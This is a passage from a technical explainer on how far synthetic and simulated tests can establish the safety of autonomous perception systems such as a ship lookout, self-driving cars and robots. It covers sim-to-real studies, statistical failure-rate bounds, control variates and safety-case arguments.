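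A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, and if the developer retrains the lookout to fix the supposed fault, the lookout may become worse at finding real ships. A hidden failure does no harm during development, but it can cause a collision once the lookout is in service.

### Why most reported failures can be false alarms

Suppose a test uses 1,000 synthetic scenes, and the lookout would fail in the real-world equivalents of 20 of them. The test detects 80% of these failures and wrongly reports a failure in 10% of the other scenes.

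| | Fails the synthetic test | Passes the synthetic test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail in reality | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Would succeed in reality | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 reported failures, or 14%, are real. The share is low because real failures are rare, and even a small error rate on the 980 scenes without one produces many false alarms. The test is still useful for finding faults, since an engineer who follows up all 114 reports finds 16 real failures, whereas 114 scenes chosen at random would contain about two.

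Passes are correct much more often, in 882 of 886 cases (99.5%), but a test that passed every scene would be correct 98% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of a real failure from 2% to about 0.45%, and further tests may not lower it any more. For example, if the lookout fails in the other four scenes because of rain on the bridge window, and the generator can't produce wet glass, the lookout could pass any number of new renderings of those scenes.

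### Repeating simulated cases with a real car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in Concord, California. The simulation used a virtual copy of the site built from laser scans and photographs. The car turned right at a junction while the pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The cases differed in when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and for how long. The open-source driving system Apollo 3.5 controlled the car both in simulation and on the track.

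Fremont and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. They chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
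| Safe, and similar only to safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Unsafe behaviour recurred in 62.5% of the runs of unsafe cases, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of safe cases, 14 (93.3%) stayed safe.

The same case could turn out very differently between runs. One of the unsafe cases was unsafe in two of its four track runs and safe in the others, so a tester who had tried it only once might have dismissed it as a false alarm. Some of the variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

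The hidden failure was also hard to predict from the simulation. The simulated car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 m. One of the cases similar only to safe ones had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 m. It stayed safe on the track, though by only 0.29 m in one run.

Even if 93.3% of simulated passes are safe on the track, the unsafe ones could outnumber the failures that the simulation finds, because the simulated car passed about 1,270 cases and failed only about 26. If 6.7% of the passes and 62.5% of the failures were unsafe on the track, there would be about 85 unsafe runs among the passes and only 16 among the failures. The figure of 85 is probably too high, since Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose several passes that were close to failures.

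Fremont and colleagues traced the six unsafe track runs to their likely causes. Four were due to poor planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only the collision was due to a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo detected objects with lidar, so the experiment provides little evidence about rendered camera images.

### Small cars on a virtual and a physical track

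Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, made many more comparisons, using a camera-guided car at 1:16 scale. They built a virtual copy of its 11 m track and tested three neural networks that steer the car along the lane. As the car drove, software degraded its camera images in one of 19 ways, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, at one of five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of laps. (The fog was artificial on both tracks, so these results don't show how the car would cope with real fog.)

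Stocco and colleagues rated each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. The rating was the same on both tracks in 165 pairs of virtual and physical laps (58%), worse on the physical track in 76 (27%) and worse on the virtual track in 44 (15%). In a separate count, 25 of the 86 laps that succeeded on the virtual track failed on the physical one (29%). Their published totals imply that about 91% of virtual failures recurred on the physical track.

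That 91% is high partly because 72% of all the physical laps ended in failure. The same figures imply that the virtual test caught about 88% of physical failures and wrongly predicted failure for about 23% of the laps that succeeded physically. If a test with those error rates covered 1,000 scenes with 20 real failures, it would detect about 18 of them and raise about 223 false alarms, so only 7% of its reported failures would be real.

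The size and direction of the error also depended on the kind of degradation. With changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, the virtual car completed 18 of 45 laps and the physical car completed 7. With simulated weather, the physical car did slightly better than the virtual one, completing 7 of 60 laps compared with 4.

Stocco and colleagues also trained separate copies of each network for the two tracks, so the systems under test had different weights. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in training rather than from the test images.

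Stocco and colleagues also tried adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the pixels calculated to push the steering to one side. In 36 pairs of laps, the result was the same on the virtual and physical tracks in 20 and worse on the virtual track in 16. They think that the noise and variety of real images make these attacks less effective. Software that searches for failures by changing individual pixels may therefore produce many false alarms.

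### Why single-image and driving tests disagree

A single-image test scores each output separately. In a closed-loop test, the output also affects the next image. If a network steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from farther left, and the network has to steer correctly from there. The new view may be less like the images the network was trained on, which makes another error more likely.

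Small errors can therefore add up quickly. Suppose a car has 2.7 m between its axles and its front wheels always point 1° too far left. On a straight road, it follows a circle with a radius of about 155 m. At 50 km/h, it is 1.5 m off course after about 1.5 seconds, unless the network corrects the error.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares the two kinds of test for three steering networks. One of them, Chauffeur, gave these results in 90 scenarios:

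| | Acceptable when driving in simulation | Unacceptable when driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable on single images | 18 | 57 |
| Unacceptable on single images | 0 | 15 |

The tests disagreed in 63.3% of scenarios for Chauffeur, and in 45.5% and 60.0% for the other two networks. In one scenario, the steering error was less than 1° in every image, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. The percentages depend partly on the limits the researchers set for an acceptable result. A stricter limit on the single-image error would have caught some of the 57, but it might also have rejected networks that drive well. The driving tests were also simulated, so any synthetic-to-real gap is additional to this disagreement.

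Stocco and colleagues found a similar mismatch between steering and driving. Their networks' steering angles did not differ significantly between the virtual and physical tracks, but the cars' positions in the lane did. A tester who compared only the steering would have concluded that the simulation matched reality.

Single-image tests can also be too strict. If a lookout system only reports ships to the crew, missing a trawler in one frame does not change the next frame, and the system may detect the trawler a second later. If the system controls the steering, a late detection can change the ship's course and everything the camera records afterwards.

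### The same systems in simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of different weights by testing the same two systems in every setting. Both systems controlled a small car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. One was a network trained on real laps to steer from camera images. The other used lidar to detect obstacles and planned a path around them.

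Besides full simulation and full reality, the experiment included two setups that combined them. In one, a real car drove on the track while the system received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, software inserted rendered obstacles into the car's live sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the lane or hitting an obstacle.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Reality |
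|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation produced both false alarms and missed failures with the same camera network. On the hard course, the simulation gave five false alarms. A real car given simulated images failed just as often, so the images are a more likely cause than the simulated steering and brakes. In the unfamiliar room, the network passed every simulated run but failed every real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulation left out the changes in surroundings that confused the network.

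The lidar system had failures on the hard course that the simulation did not reveal. To find the cause, the researchers gave the system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles, and the system then completed all eight real runs. The fault was therefore in detecting the obstacles, which the simulation had made too easy.

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as reality in every row. This makes sense, because only the inserted obstacles were artificial, while the background, light and sensor noise were real. The evidence is limited to a small car, stationary obstacles and three to eight runs per setting. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, so a more realistic simulator might have performed better.

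A ship's crew could test a lookout similarly by inserting a rendered trawler into the live camera feed while no other ship is near. In fog, the images would include the real fog and camera noise, but the software would still have to fade the trawler correctly for its distance.

### Rebuilding generated scenes

Researchers have also checked images from generative models by rebuilding the scenes with real objects. For *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of a robot's workspace to show coloured lights, new objects, a nearby person or a different table height. They predicted the robot's success rate from how unusual each edited image was to the network controlling it. They then physically set up all twelve conditions and ran more than 500 trials with two control networks.

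The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other. With only about 20 trials per condition, chance could explain much of this difference. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success more than having a person stand nearby. The new height cut one network's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

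*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested robot control software in closed loop, with a video model generating the result of each movement. Comparison with more than 1,600 real trials showed that the model was good at ranking different versions of the software but overestimated how often the robots failed. The team also found unsafe behaviour in generated scenes and reproduced examples of it with real objects. These examples show that such failures can occur in the real world, but not how often they do.

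*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four of six simulated small-drone failures recurred in field tests. The researchers suspect that one reason the other two did not recur was an inaccurate simulation of the geofence, the virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. The six failures were in the software that switches between flight modes, so the result may not apply to vision systems.

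### Following up failures and passes

The share of simulated failures that recurred in the real world ranges from none of five runs, for the camera network on the hard course, to about 91% on Stocco and colleagues' track, so a tester can't assume any particular rate for a new lookout. But a synthetic failure can be useful even if most don't recur, because it gives the tester a specific scene to try with real equipment. If the lookout repeatedly misses a real ship in that scene, the fault is real even if the synthetic image was crude.

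A single real test can confirm a synthetic failure but not a synthetic pass, because the lookout might fail the next time. In all three experiments that repeated simulated passes with real cars, some of those passes became failures. Synthetic passes are therefore weaker evidence than synthetic failures, and a tester should not substitute them for real tests of the same conditions.

Industrial robot engineers seem to draw a similar distinction. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), they report that simulated failures matched those of real robots, but one engineer said they would still retest in the real world. These opinions do not measure how often simulated failures also occur on real robots.

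Using several simulators can reduce the number of false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes treating a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. Even two would help a lot if their errors were independent. In the example with 1,000 scenes, if each simulator caught 80% of real failures and wrongly flagged 10% of the other scenes, about 13 real failures and 10 false alarms would appear in both. More than half of these shared reports would be real, compared with 14% of the reports from one simulator. However, the tester would miss seven real failures instead of four, so failures that occur in only one simulator are worth listing for later checks.

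To look for hidden failures, the tester has to repeat some of the successful virtual tests in reality. Stocco and colleagues tried choosing which to repeat by how uncertain the network was. They ran each image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Of the 86 successful virtual laps, repeating only the 42 in which the network was most uncertain would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. They set the uncertainty cut-off using the same laps, so the method might do less well on new ones. In the four failures it missed, the network was fairly certain, but the physical car left the track and could not get back.

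## What failure rate can synthetic tests establish?

A confirmed failure gives the developer something to repair, but a claim that a lookout is safe enough usually needs a number, such as the share of encounters in which it misses a ship. A generator can easily supply ten thousand encounters. The lowest failure rate these can establish depends on how many encounters the lookout passes and how well synthetic results predict real ones.

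### What a run of passes is worth

Suppose the lookout finds the ship in all of n test scenes. If its true failure rate is p and the scenes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a lookout passes all n test scenes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n, because a lookout with a higher rate would pass the whole test less than one time in twenty. The 3 is −ln 0.05 = 2.996, rounded up. After 300 passes the bound is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one miss in 300 scenes gives a bound of 1.6%.

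After a failure, a developer may want to repair the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under that approach, if the lookout fails one of its first few tests, supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.03% takes about 15,800 tests instead of 10,000.

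The scenes also have to be independent. Successive frames of one encounter are nearly the same test, so 10,000 frames from 100 encounters support a bound closer to 3% than to 0.03%. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe independence between successive decisions of a driving monitor as "only approximate, at best". They also show that a log recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor uses it cautiously. Tests of a lookout should therefore count missed ships and false positives separately.

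The system under test must stay the same throughout. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the usual calculation assumes a constant failure probability per mile, but that developers typically update self-driving cars while road testing continues.

The bound applies only to the kinds of scene that the generator draws at random, in the proportions it draws them. Scenes from a pairwise set or a search for failures therefore can't be used to calculate it.

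### Why real testing takes so long

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

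That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for less serious events takes much less driving. The fleet could be shown to match the human rate of reported injuries after 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. A fleet of a thousand cars would need a tenth of the time in each case.

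Rare conditions cause the same problem at sea. Establishing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 encounters without a miss, which is five months of travel for a ferry that meets 20 ships a day. If 2% of its encounters happen in fog, establishing the same rate for fog takes more than 20 years.

### Weighting each condition by its exposure

A generator can produce fog on demand, so the tester can measure each condition separately and combine the results afterwards. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the formula for self-driving cars:

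θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₘwₘ

Here θ is the overall failure rate, θ₁ is the failure rate in the first condition, and w₁ is that condition's share of real operation, known as its exposure weight. The table applies the formula to a lookout, assuming for now that the miss rates are correct.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the total | Contribution if fog is twice as common |
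|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 93% | 0.2% | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| Haze | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Fog | 2% | 20% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.64% | 1.03% |

Fog makes up 2% of the encounters but causes nearly two-thirds of the misses. If its true share is 4%, and clear weather's share is two points lower, the overall miss rate rises by 0.02 × (20% − 0.2%), or about 0.4 percentage points. A two-point error in the split between clear weather and haze would change the overall rate by only 0.016 percentage points.

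Errors of this size are easy to make. If a ship's log contains 100 encounters and two were in fog, the true share of encounters in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which would put the total miss rate between 0.3% and 1.6%. Weather records can narrow the range for fog, but they only give the hours of fog, and traffic may be lighter in those hours.

The weights also affect how the tester should divide the tests. If the lookout passes every test, the 95% bound on its overall failure rate is three times the largest w/n for any condition, where n is the number of tests in that condition, because in the worst case all the undetected failures are in the condition with the fewest tests for its share. With 10,000 tests divided in the same proportions as real encounters, the bound is 0.03%. If the tester runs half of them in fog, the other 98% of encounters get only 5,000 tests and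 the overall bound nearly doubles, to 0.059%, but the bound for fog alone improves from 1.5% to 0.06%.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in finding faults. In their example, testing each condition equally often is more likely than random driving to reveal a fault in a condition that is rarer on the road than in the test, but less likely to reveal a fault in a common condition.

### Combining synthetic tests with real images

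These bounds concern failures on synthetic images. To reach a claim about real ones, the tester can divide the real failures into those that also occur in the matching synthetic test and hidden failures, which don't. The share of scenes where the lookout fails both tests can't exceed the synthetic failure rate, so

real failure rate ≤ synthetic failure rate + hidden-failure rate

The tester can bound the synthetic failure rate with many synthetic tests, and the hidden-failure rate with paired images. Suppose the lookout passes 10,000 synthetic tests and 300 pairs contain no hidden failure. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the 3 becomes −ln 0.025 = 3.69. The synthetic failure rate is then at most 0.037% and the hidden-failure rate at most 1.23%, for a total of at most 1.27%.

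But the 300 pairs include 300 real images. If the lookout found the ship in all of them, those images alone give a bound of 1.0%, so the other 10,000 synthetic results have not tightened it. Dividing the 5% differently doesn't help, because even if the tester knew that the synthetic failure rate was exactly zero, the limit on hidden failures from 300 pairs would still be 1.0%.

The sum can be useful when the lookout sometimes fails and the synthetic images reproduce those failures. Suppose the lookout misses the ship in six of the 300 real images and in the synthetic versions of the same six. Suppose it also fails 200 of the 10,000 synthetic tests. The real images alone give a bound of about 3.9%. The synthetic failure rate is at most 2.3%, and adding 1.23% for hidden failures gives a bound of 3.5%. The improvement is modest even though the synthetic images reproduced every real failure.

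### Using the correlation between real and synthetic results

A more efficient method is to use synthetic results to correct for chance in the choice of real images. Suppose the lookout misses the ship in 6% of 300 real images and in 8% of their synthetic counterparts. On 10,000 other synthetic images of the same range of conditions, it misses only 7%. The 300 scenes were probably a little harder than average, so 6% is probably too high. The corrected estimate is

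real miss rate = 6% − β × (8% − 7%)

where β is set according to how closely the real results follow the synthetic ones. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 5.2%. Statisticians call the synthetic result a control variate. It doesn't matter if synthetic images are harder than real ones on average, because the method uses only the difference between two synthetic scores.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the real and synthetic results in each pair. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs, k further synthetic tests and the best value of β, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

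1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)

With very many synthetic tests, the variance approaches 1 − ρ² times its original value. At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 0.19, so each real image gives the same precision as 1/0.19 = 5.3 real images without the correction. At ρ = 0.3 the equivalent is only 1.1 images.

A synthetic test can be good at finding faults and still correlate weakly with real results. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, the synthetic test caught 16 of 20 real failures but raised 98 false alarms, so its correlation with the real results is 0.31. To reach 0.9, it would have to catch about 18 of the 20 and raise only two false alarms. Rosenzweig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 for whole street images, which would make each real image worth about 1.2 real images used alone.

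Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, applied the method to recorded drives and simulated versions made by neural reconstruction. They used 138 pairs of real and simulated episodes from intersections, plus 781 further simulated episodes, to estimate how close the car came to another vehicle on average. The paired results had a correlation of 0.995, and adding simulation cut the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real episodes. More simulated episodes would have increased the gain, up to a limit where each real episode gave as much precision as about 100 without simulation.

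This result is encouraging for testing on reconstructions, but it doesn't show that the method works for missed objects. The simulator started from the recorded scenes, so it probably reproduced the ordinary gaps between cars easily, but a perception failure may depend on much finer image details. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may not capture the rare cases that matter most for safety.

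They also tried it on a four-legged robot, comparing how accurately it followed speed commands in simulation and reality. The correlation between the two was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. However, the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6% in total.

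### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method that combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions. In the basic version, the tester averages all the synthetic results and adds the rectifier, which is the average difference (real minus synthetic) across the pairs. This is the same as setting β to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a version in which the user chooses how much weight to give the synthetic results.

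That choice matters when the correlation is low. The table shows how many ordinary real images each paired image can replace, assuming that real and synthetic results vary equally.

| Correlation | Best β, unlimited synthetic tests | Best β, 300 pairs and 10,000 synthetic tests | β = 1, unlimited synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
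| 0.99 | 50 | 21 | 50 |

With β = 1, the estimate is still correct on average, but whenever the correlation is below 0.5 it is less precise than an estimate from real tests alone.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to test two systems that control a robot arm from camera images. In one experiment, the arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They paired real and simulated trials for 60 objects and added simulated trials with up to 700 others. The average correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their measure of trials saved, matching this with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort.

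The saving was smaller when the correlation was weaker. With the second control system, simulation saved about 20% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.59 and none when it was −0.05. Adding more simulated trials could not make up for a weak correlation. When Badithela and colleagues drew up to 50,000 simulated trials from their collection, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely they could estimate the rectifier.

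They also warn that control variates can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few pairs, because the tester has to estimate the variance from the same small sample. Their own intervals avoid this problem only if the extra simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the real ones. This was only approximately true in the experiment, because the extra objects came from a separate collection of 3D models.

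### When failures are too rare to compare

If a lookout misses one ship in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 real images contain no misses. The tester then can't calculate a correlation for misses or use the pairs to tell whether the synthetic images reproduce them. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample can make an inaccurate simulator look accurate, because neither shows any failures.

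They use an invented example to illustrate the problem of checking a simulator with more frequent events. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but calculate only 83%. The developer improves the simulator, which then gives 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes the check. A run of 50,000 simulated scenarios then gives a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

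That narrow interval covers only the failure rate in simulation. The check allowed a difference of two percentage points, so a real failure rate of 4.5% would still be consistent with the check. Running more simulated scenarios reduces the sampling error but not the simulator's bias. Checking each new version against the same 500 real scenarios also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

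### Clear-weather pairs and storms

All these methods need pairs that represent the conditions the claim covers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations. For a lookout, the opposite is more likely, because most usable recordings come from clear days.

Suppose all 300 pairs come from clear weather, the lookout finds every ship in them, and 2% of encounters happen in storms. The pairs don't limit the rate of hidden failures in storms, so the tester must allow for a lookout that misses every ship there. The bound on the overall failure rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 3%. If the pairs instead followed the real mix of weather, about six would show storms. Six passes limit the failure rate in storms only to 39%, and limiting it to 1% would take about 300 storm pairs. Zhi and colleagues likewise conclude from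 their drone tests that developers must validate synthetic images separately for each task and set of operating conditions.

A tester without storm pairs could try to infer the synthetic-to-real gap from other conditions. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes estimating the gap by treating related tasks as exchangeable, so that no task is more likely than another to have the largest gap. If a tester had measured the gap in 19 conditions and storms were exchangeable with them, the gap in storms would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. But storms bring spray, steep waves and a rolling camera, which are hard to simulate, so their gap may well be the largest.

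## When can a safety case rest on synthetic tests?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A statistical bound on missed ships is only one part. The developer also has to explain why the test scenes, the images and the comparison with real results justify applying that bound at sea.

### The argument for one claim

Suppose the developer of a ship lookout system wants to claim that, in daylight fog with visibility of at least 1,000 m, the system reports any ship at least 20 m long before it comes within 500 m, in at least 99% of encounters.

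Each number affects how hard the task is. By the fog equation, a ship 500 m away in 1,000 m visibility keeps 14% of its contrast. Seen side-on, a 20 m ship would be 67 pixels long in the example camera's image, so faintness is a bigger problem than size. Two ships 500 m apart, approaching each other at 6 knots each, would meet in 81 seconds. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the crew can react and turn in that time, which no image test can provide.

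There also has to be a way to detect when the claim stops applying. In *Investigation of Statutory and Class society Based Requirements for Electronic Lookout*, Bolbot, Owen and colleagues (2023) list 13 functions for a lookout system that works alongside an officer on the bridge, including recognising the visibility level and alerting the officer when conditions are outside the system's design limits. At 800 m visibility, a ship 500 m away keeps only 9% of its contrast. If the system estimates the visibility as 1,000 m instead, the officer doesn't know that the claim no longer holds.

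The argument from synthetic tests to this claim has four steps:

| Step | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The scenes cover the conditions | Parameter list, hazard checklist, records of the route | The list contains only what someone thought of |
| The images are valid | Checked labels, calibrated sensor model, measured fog density | The lookout may rely on details that nobody checked |
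| The results transfer | Real and synthetic images of the same ships in fog | Most pairs come from milder weather |
| The numbers suffice | Enough independent scenes and enough pairs | The real images in the pairs may support the claim just as well alone |

Nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete, but the developer can estimate how much it leaves out. If an engineer reviews 300 independent foggy encounters from the ship's own recordings and can describe all of them with the listed parameters, then with 95% confidence, unlisted conditions occur in at most 1% of such encounters. But the lookout could fail in every one of those, which could account for all of the 1% of misses that the claim allows. If the parameters described all of 3,000 encounters, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%. The engineer would also have to recognise unlisted conditions in the recordings, which is difficult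 for subtle camera effects.

Checks on labels and contrast can't rule out that the lookout gives right answers for the wrong reason. The developer can look for such cases by running the lookout on the same scenes made by a second generator, or by comparing the parts of the image that the lookout's output depends on.

A prediction made in advance is better evidence than a match found afterwards that synthetic results carry over to real scenes. The developer could use synthetic tests to predict the lookout's miss rate in the coming winter's fog, record the prediction, and compare it with the actual rate. If they instead adjust the simulated fog until it matches last winter's photographs, those photographs can no longer serve as an independent check.

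The number of pairs is a harder problem, because the paired bound requires at least 300 foggy pairs, and the real images in those pairs would alone support the 99% claim. The synthetic tests are mainly useful for covering combinations of ship, light and fog that don't occur in the 300 real encounters.

The argument holds only if all four steps do. If the developer is 95% confident in each step, their confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% risks of error can add up. To be sure of at least 95% overall, they would need 98.75% confidence in each step. The figures for coverage and validity are mostly judgement, so the calculation shows only that four fairly good steps may not make a very good argument.

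Work on one step can also weaken another. If a validity check rejects images in which people can't find the ship, it will mostly remove those with the thickest fog, and the remaining images may no longer cover the stated conditions. The safety case should therefore record how many images each check removed and which conditions those images showed.

### When training and test images share a generator

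A developer who trains and tests a lookout on images from one renderer lacks independent evidence, even if no image is in both sets. In *LARD 2.0*, the runway detector trained on X-Plane images did poorly on images from the other four sources. A safety case that cited only its score on other X-Plane images would not have shown this.

One remedy is for someone other than the manufacturer to supply the test images. *VerifAI*, a study by Koch, Stach and colleagues for Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency, proposes an audit for AI systems on ships. The manufacturer first defines the operational design domain and describes every input to the system. The auditor checks that the two match, then finds or generates test data that the manufacturer did not use in development. The manufacturer may inspect a sample and point out differences from the inputs it expects. Finally, the auditor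 tests the system throughout its domain and also outside it, where the system should stay inactive.

Koch and colleagues consider generated data promising because the manufacturer won't have trained on it, it can be very varied, and it can come with correct labels. Their examples are pictures by DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, from prompts such as "fleet of ships on the horizon during a storm". These pictures would be difficult to use in an audit because a text prompt doesn't set the distance to a ship or the visibility, and this kind of image generator doesn't supply boxes around the ships. The auditor would have to label the pictures by hand and estimate the distance and visibility.

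Test images could all be new and still share artefacts with the training images if the manufacturer trained its lookout on pictures from the same public model that the auditor uses. The auditor should therefore ask which generators the manufacturer used, as well as which images.

Koch and colleagues also assume that a mixture of real images and altered versions of them makes a better test set than purely synthetic or purely real images. They base this on a finding that training on such mixtures improved performance more than training on purely synthetic sets. Images that are good for training can be bad for testing, so the assumption needs its own experiment.

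The example audit requires the lookout to identify at least 95% of ships correctly and to mistake no more than 5% of other objects for ships. A score over the whole test set can hide a complete failure in one condition. If 4% of the ships are in fog and the lookout misses all of them but finds every other ship, it scores 96% and meets the 95% requirement. To support a claim about fog, the auditor would have to apply that requirement to the foggy images separately.

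### Tuning a lookout until it passes

Even an independent test set loses its value if the developer keeps reusing it. Suppose a lookout misses 1% of the ships in a generator's foggy scenes. The chance that it completes 300 independent scenes without a miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, which is about the 5% risk of error in a 95% bound.

Now suppose the developer tests 20 equally bad versions of the lookout and submits one that passes. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. Versions of one system usually share most of their weaknesses, which makes a lucky pass less likely. But the developer also studies each failure before making the next version, which makes a pass on those 300 scenes more likely even if the lookout gets no better at finding ships in general.

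If the developer had finalized all 20 versions before the first test, they could correct for the number of attempts by dividing the 5% risk among them. The bound after 300 passes would then be 2% instead of 1%. This correction doesn't work when the results of one test influence the next version, so the developer then needs new scenes for the final test.

A generator can easily supply new scenes, but these only prevent the lookout system from being tuned to particular scenes. The system may still have adapted to the generator's waves, fog and small collection of ship models. In the *SimuShips* experiment, adding simulated images to the training set tripled a ship detector's score on other simulated images but hardly changed its score on real ones.

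The developer could reserve a second simulator for the final test. If the lookout fails and the developer repairs it and retests it in the same simulator, that simulator also becomes part of development. The safety case should therefore list every version the developer tested, with its results, so that an assessor can tell how many attempts came before the successful one.

### Effects and weather outside the validation

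A test can only support requirements that the simulator can represent. Bolbot and colleagues derive a requirement from the collision regulations and existing guidelines that a lookout must recognise the shapes ships hoist by day, such as the black balls of a vessel that can't manoeuvre, while its own ship pitches and rolls. At the minimum width of 0.6 m, a ball 500 m away covers only 2 pixels in the example camera, so motion blur could easily hide it. The port simulator ASVSim leaves out pitch and roll, so passing tests in it would not show that the lookout meets this requirement.

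This omission is easy to find because the ASVSim paper describes it, but others are found only after a failure. In the small-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the camera network passed every simulated run in an unfamiliar room and failed every real one. Only afterwards could the researchers suggest what the simulation had left out.

For such reasons, Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, doubt that a fixed set of test cases can show how well a learned system will perform in service. They suggest restricting the situations in which the system works alone and having it hand over to a person when it is uncertain. The developer then has less to prove about difficult scenes, but must prove that the system recognises them in time, which can't safely be assumed. When Stocco and colleagues used a steering network's uncertainty to look for hidden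 failures, the network was fairly certain in four of the 25 cases.

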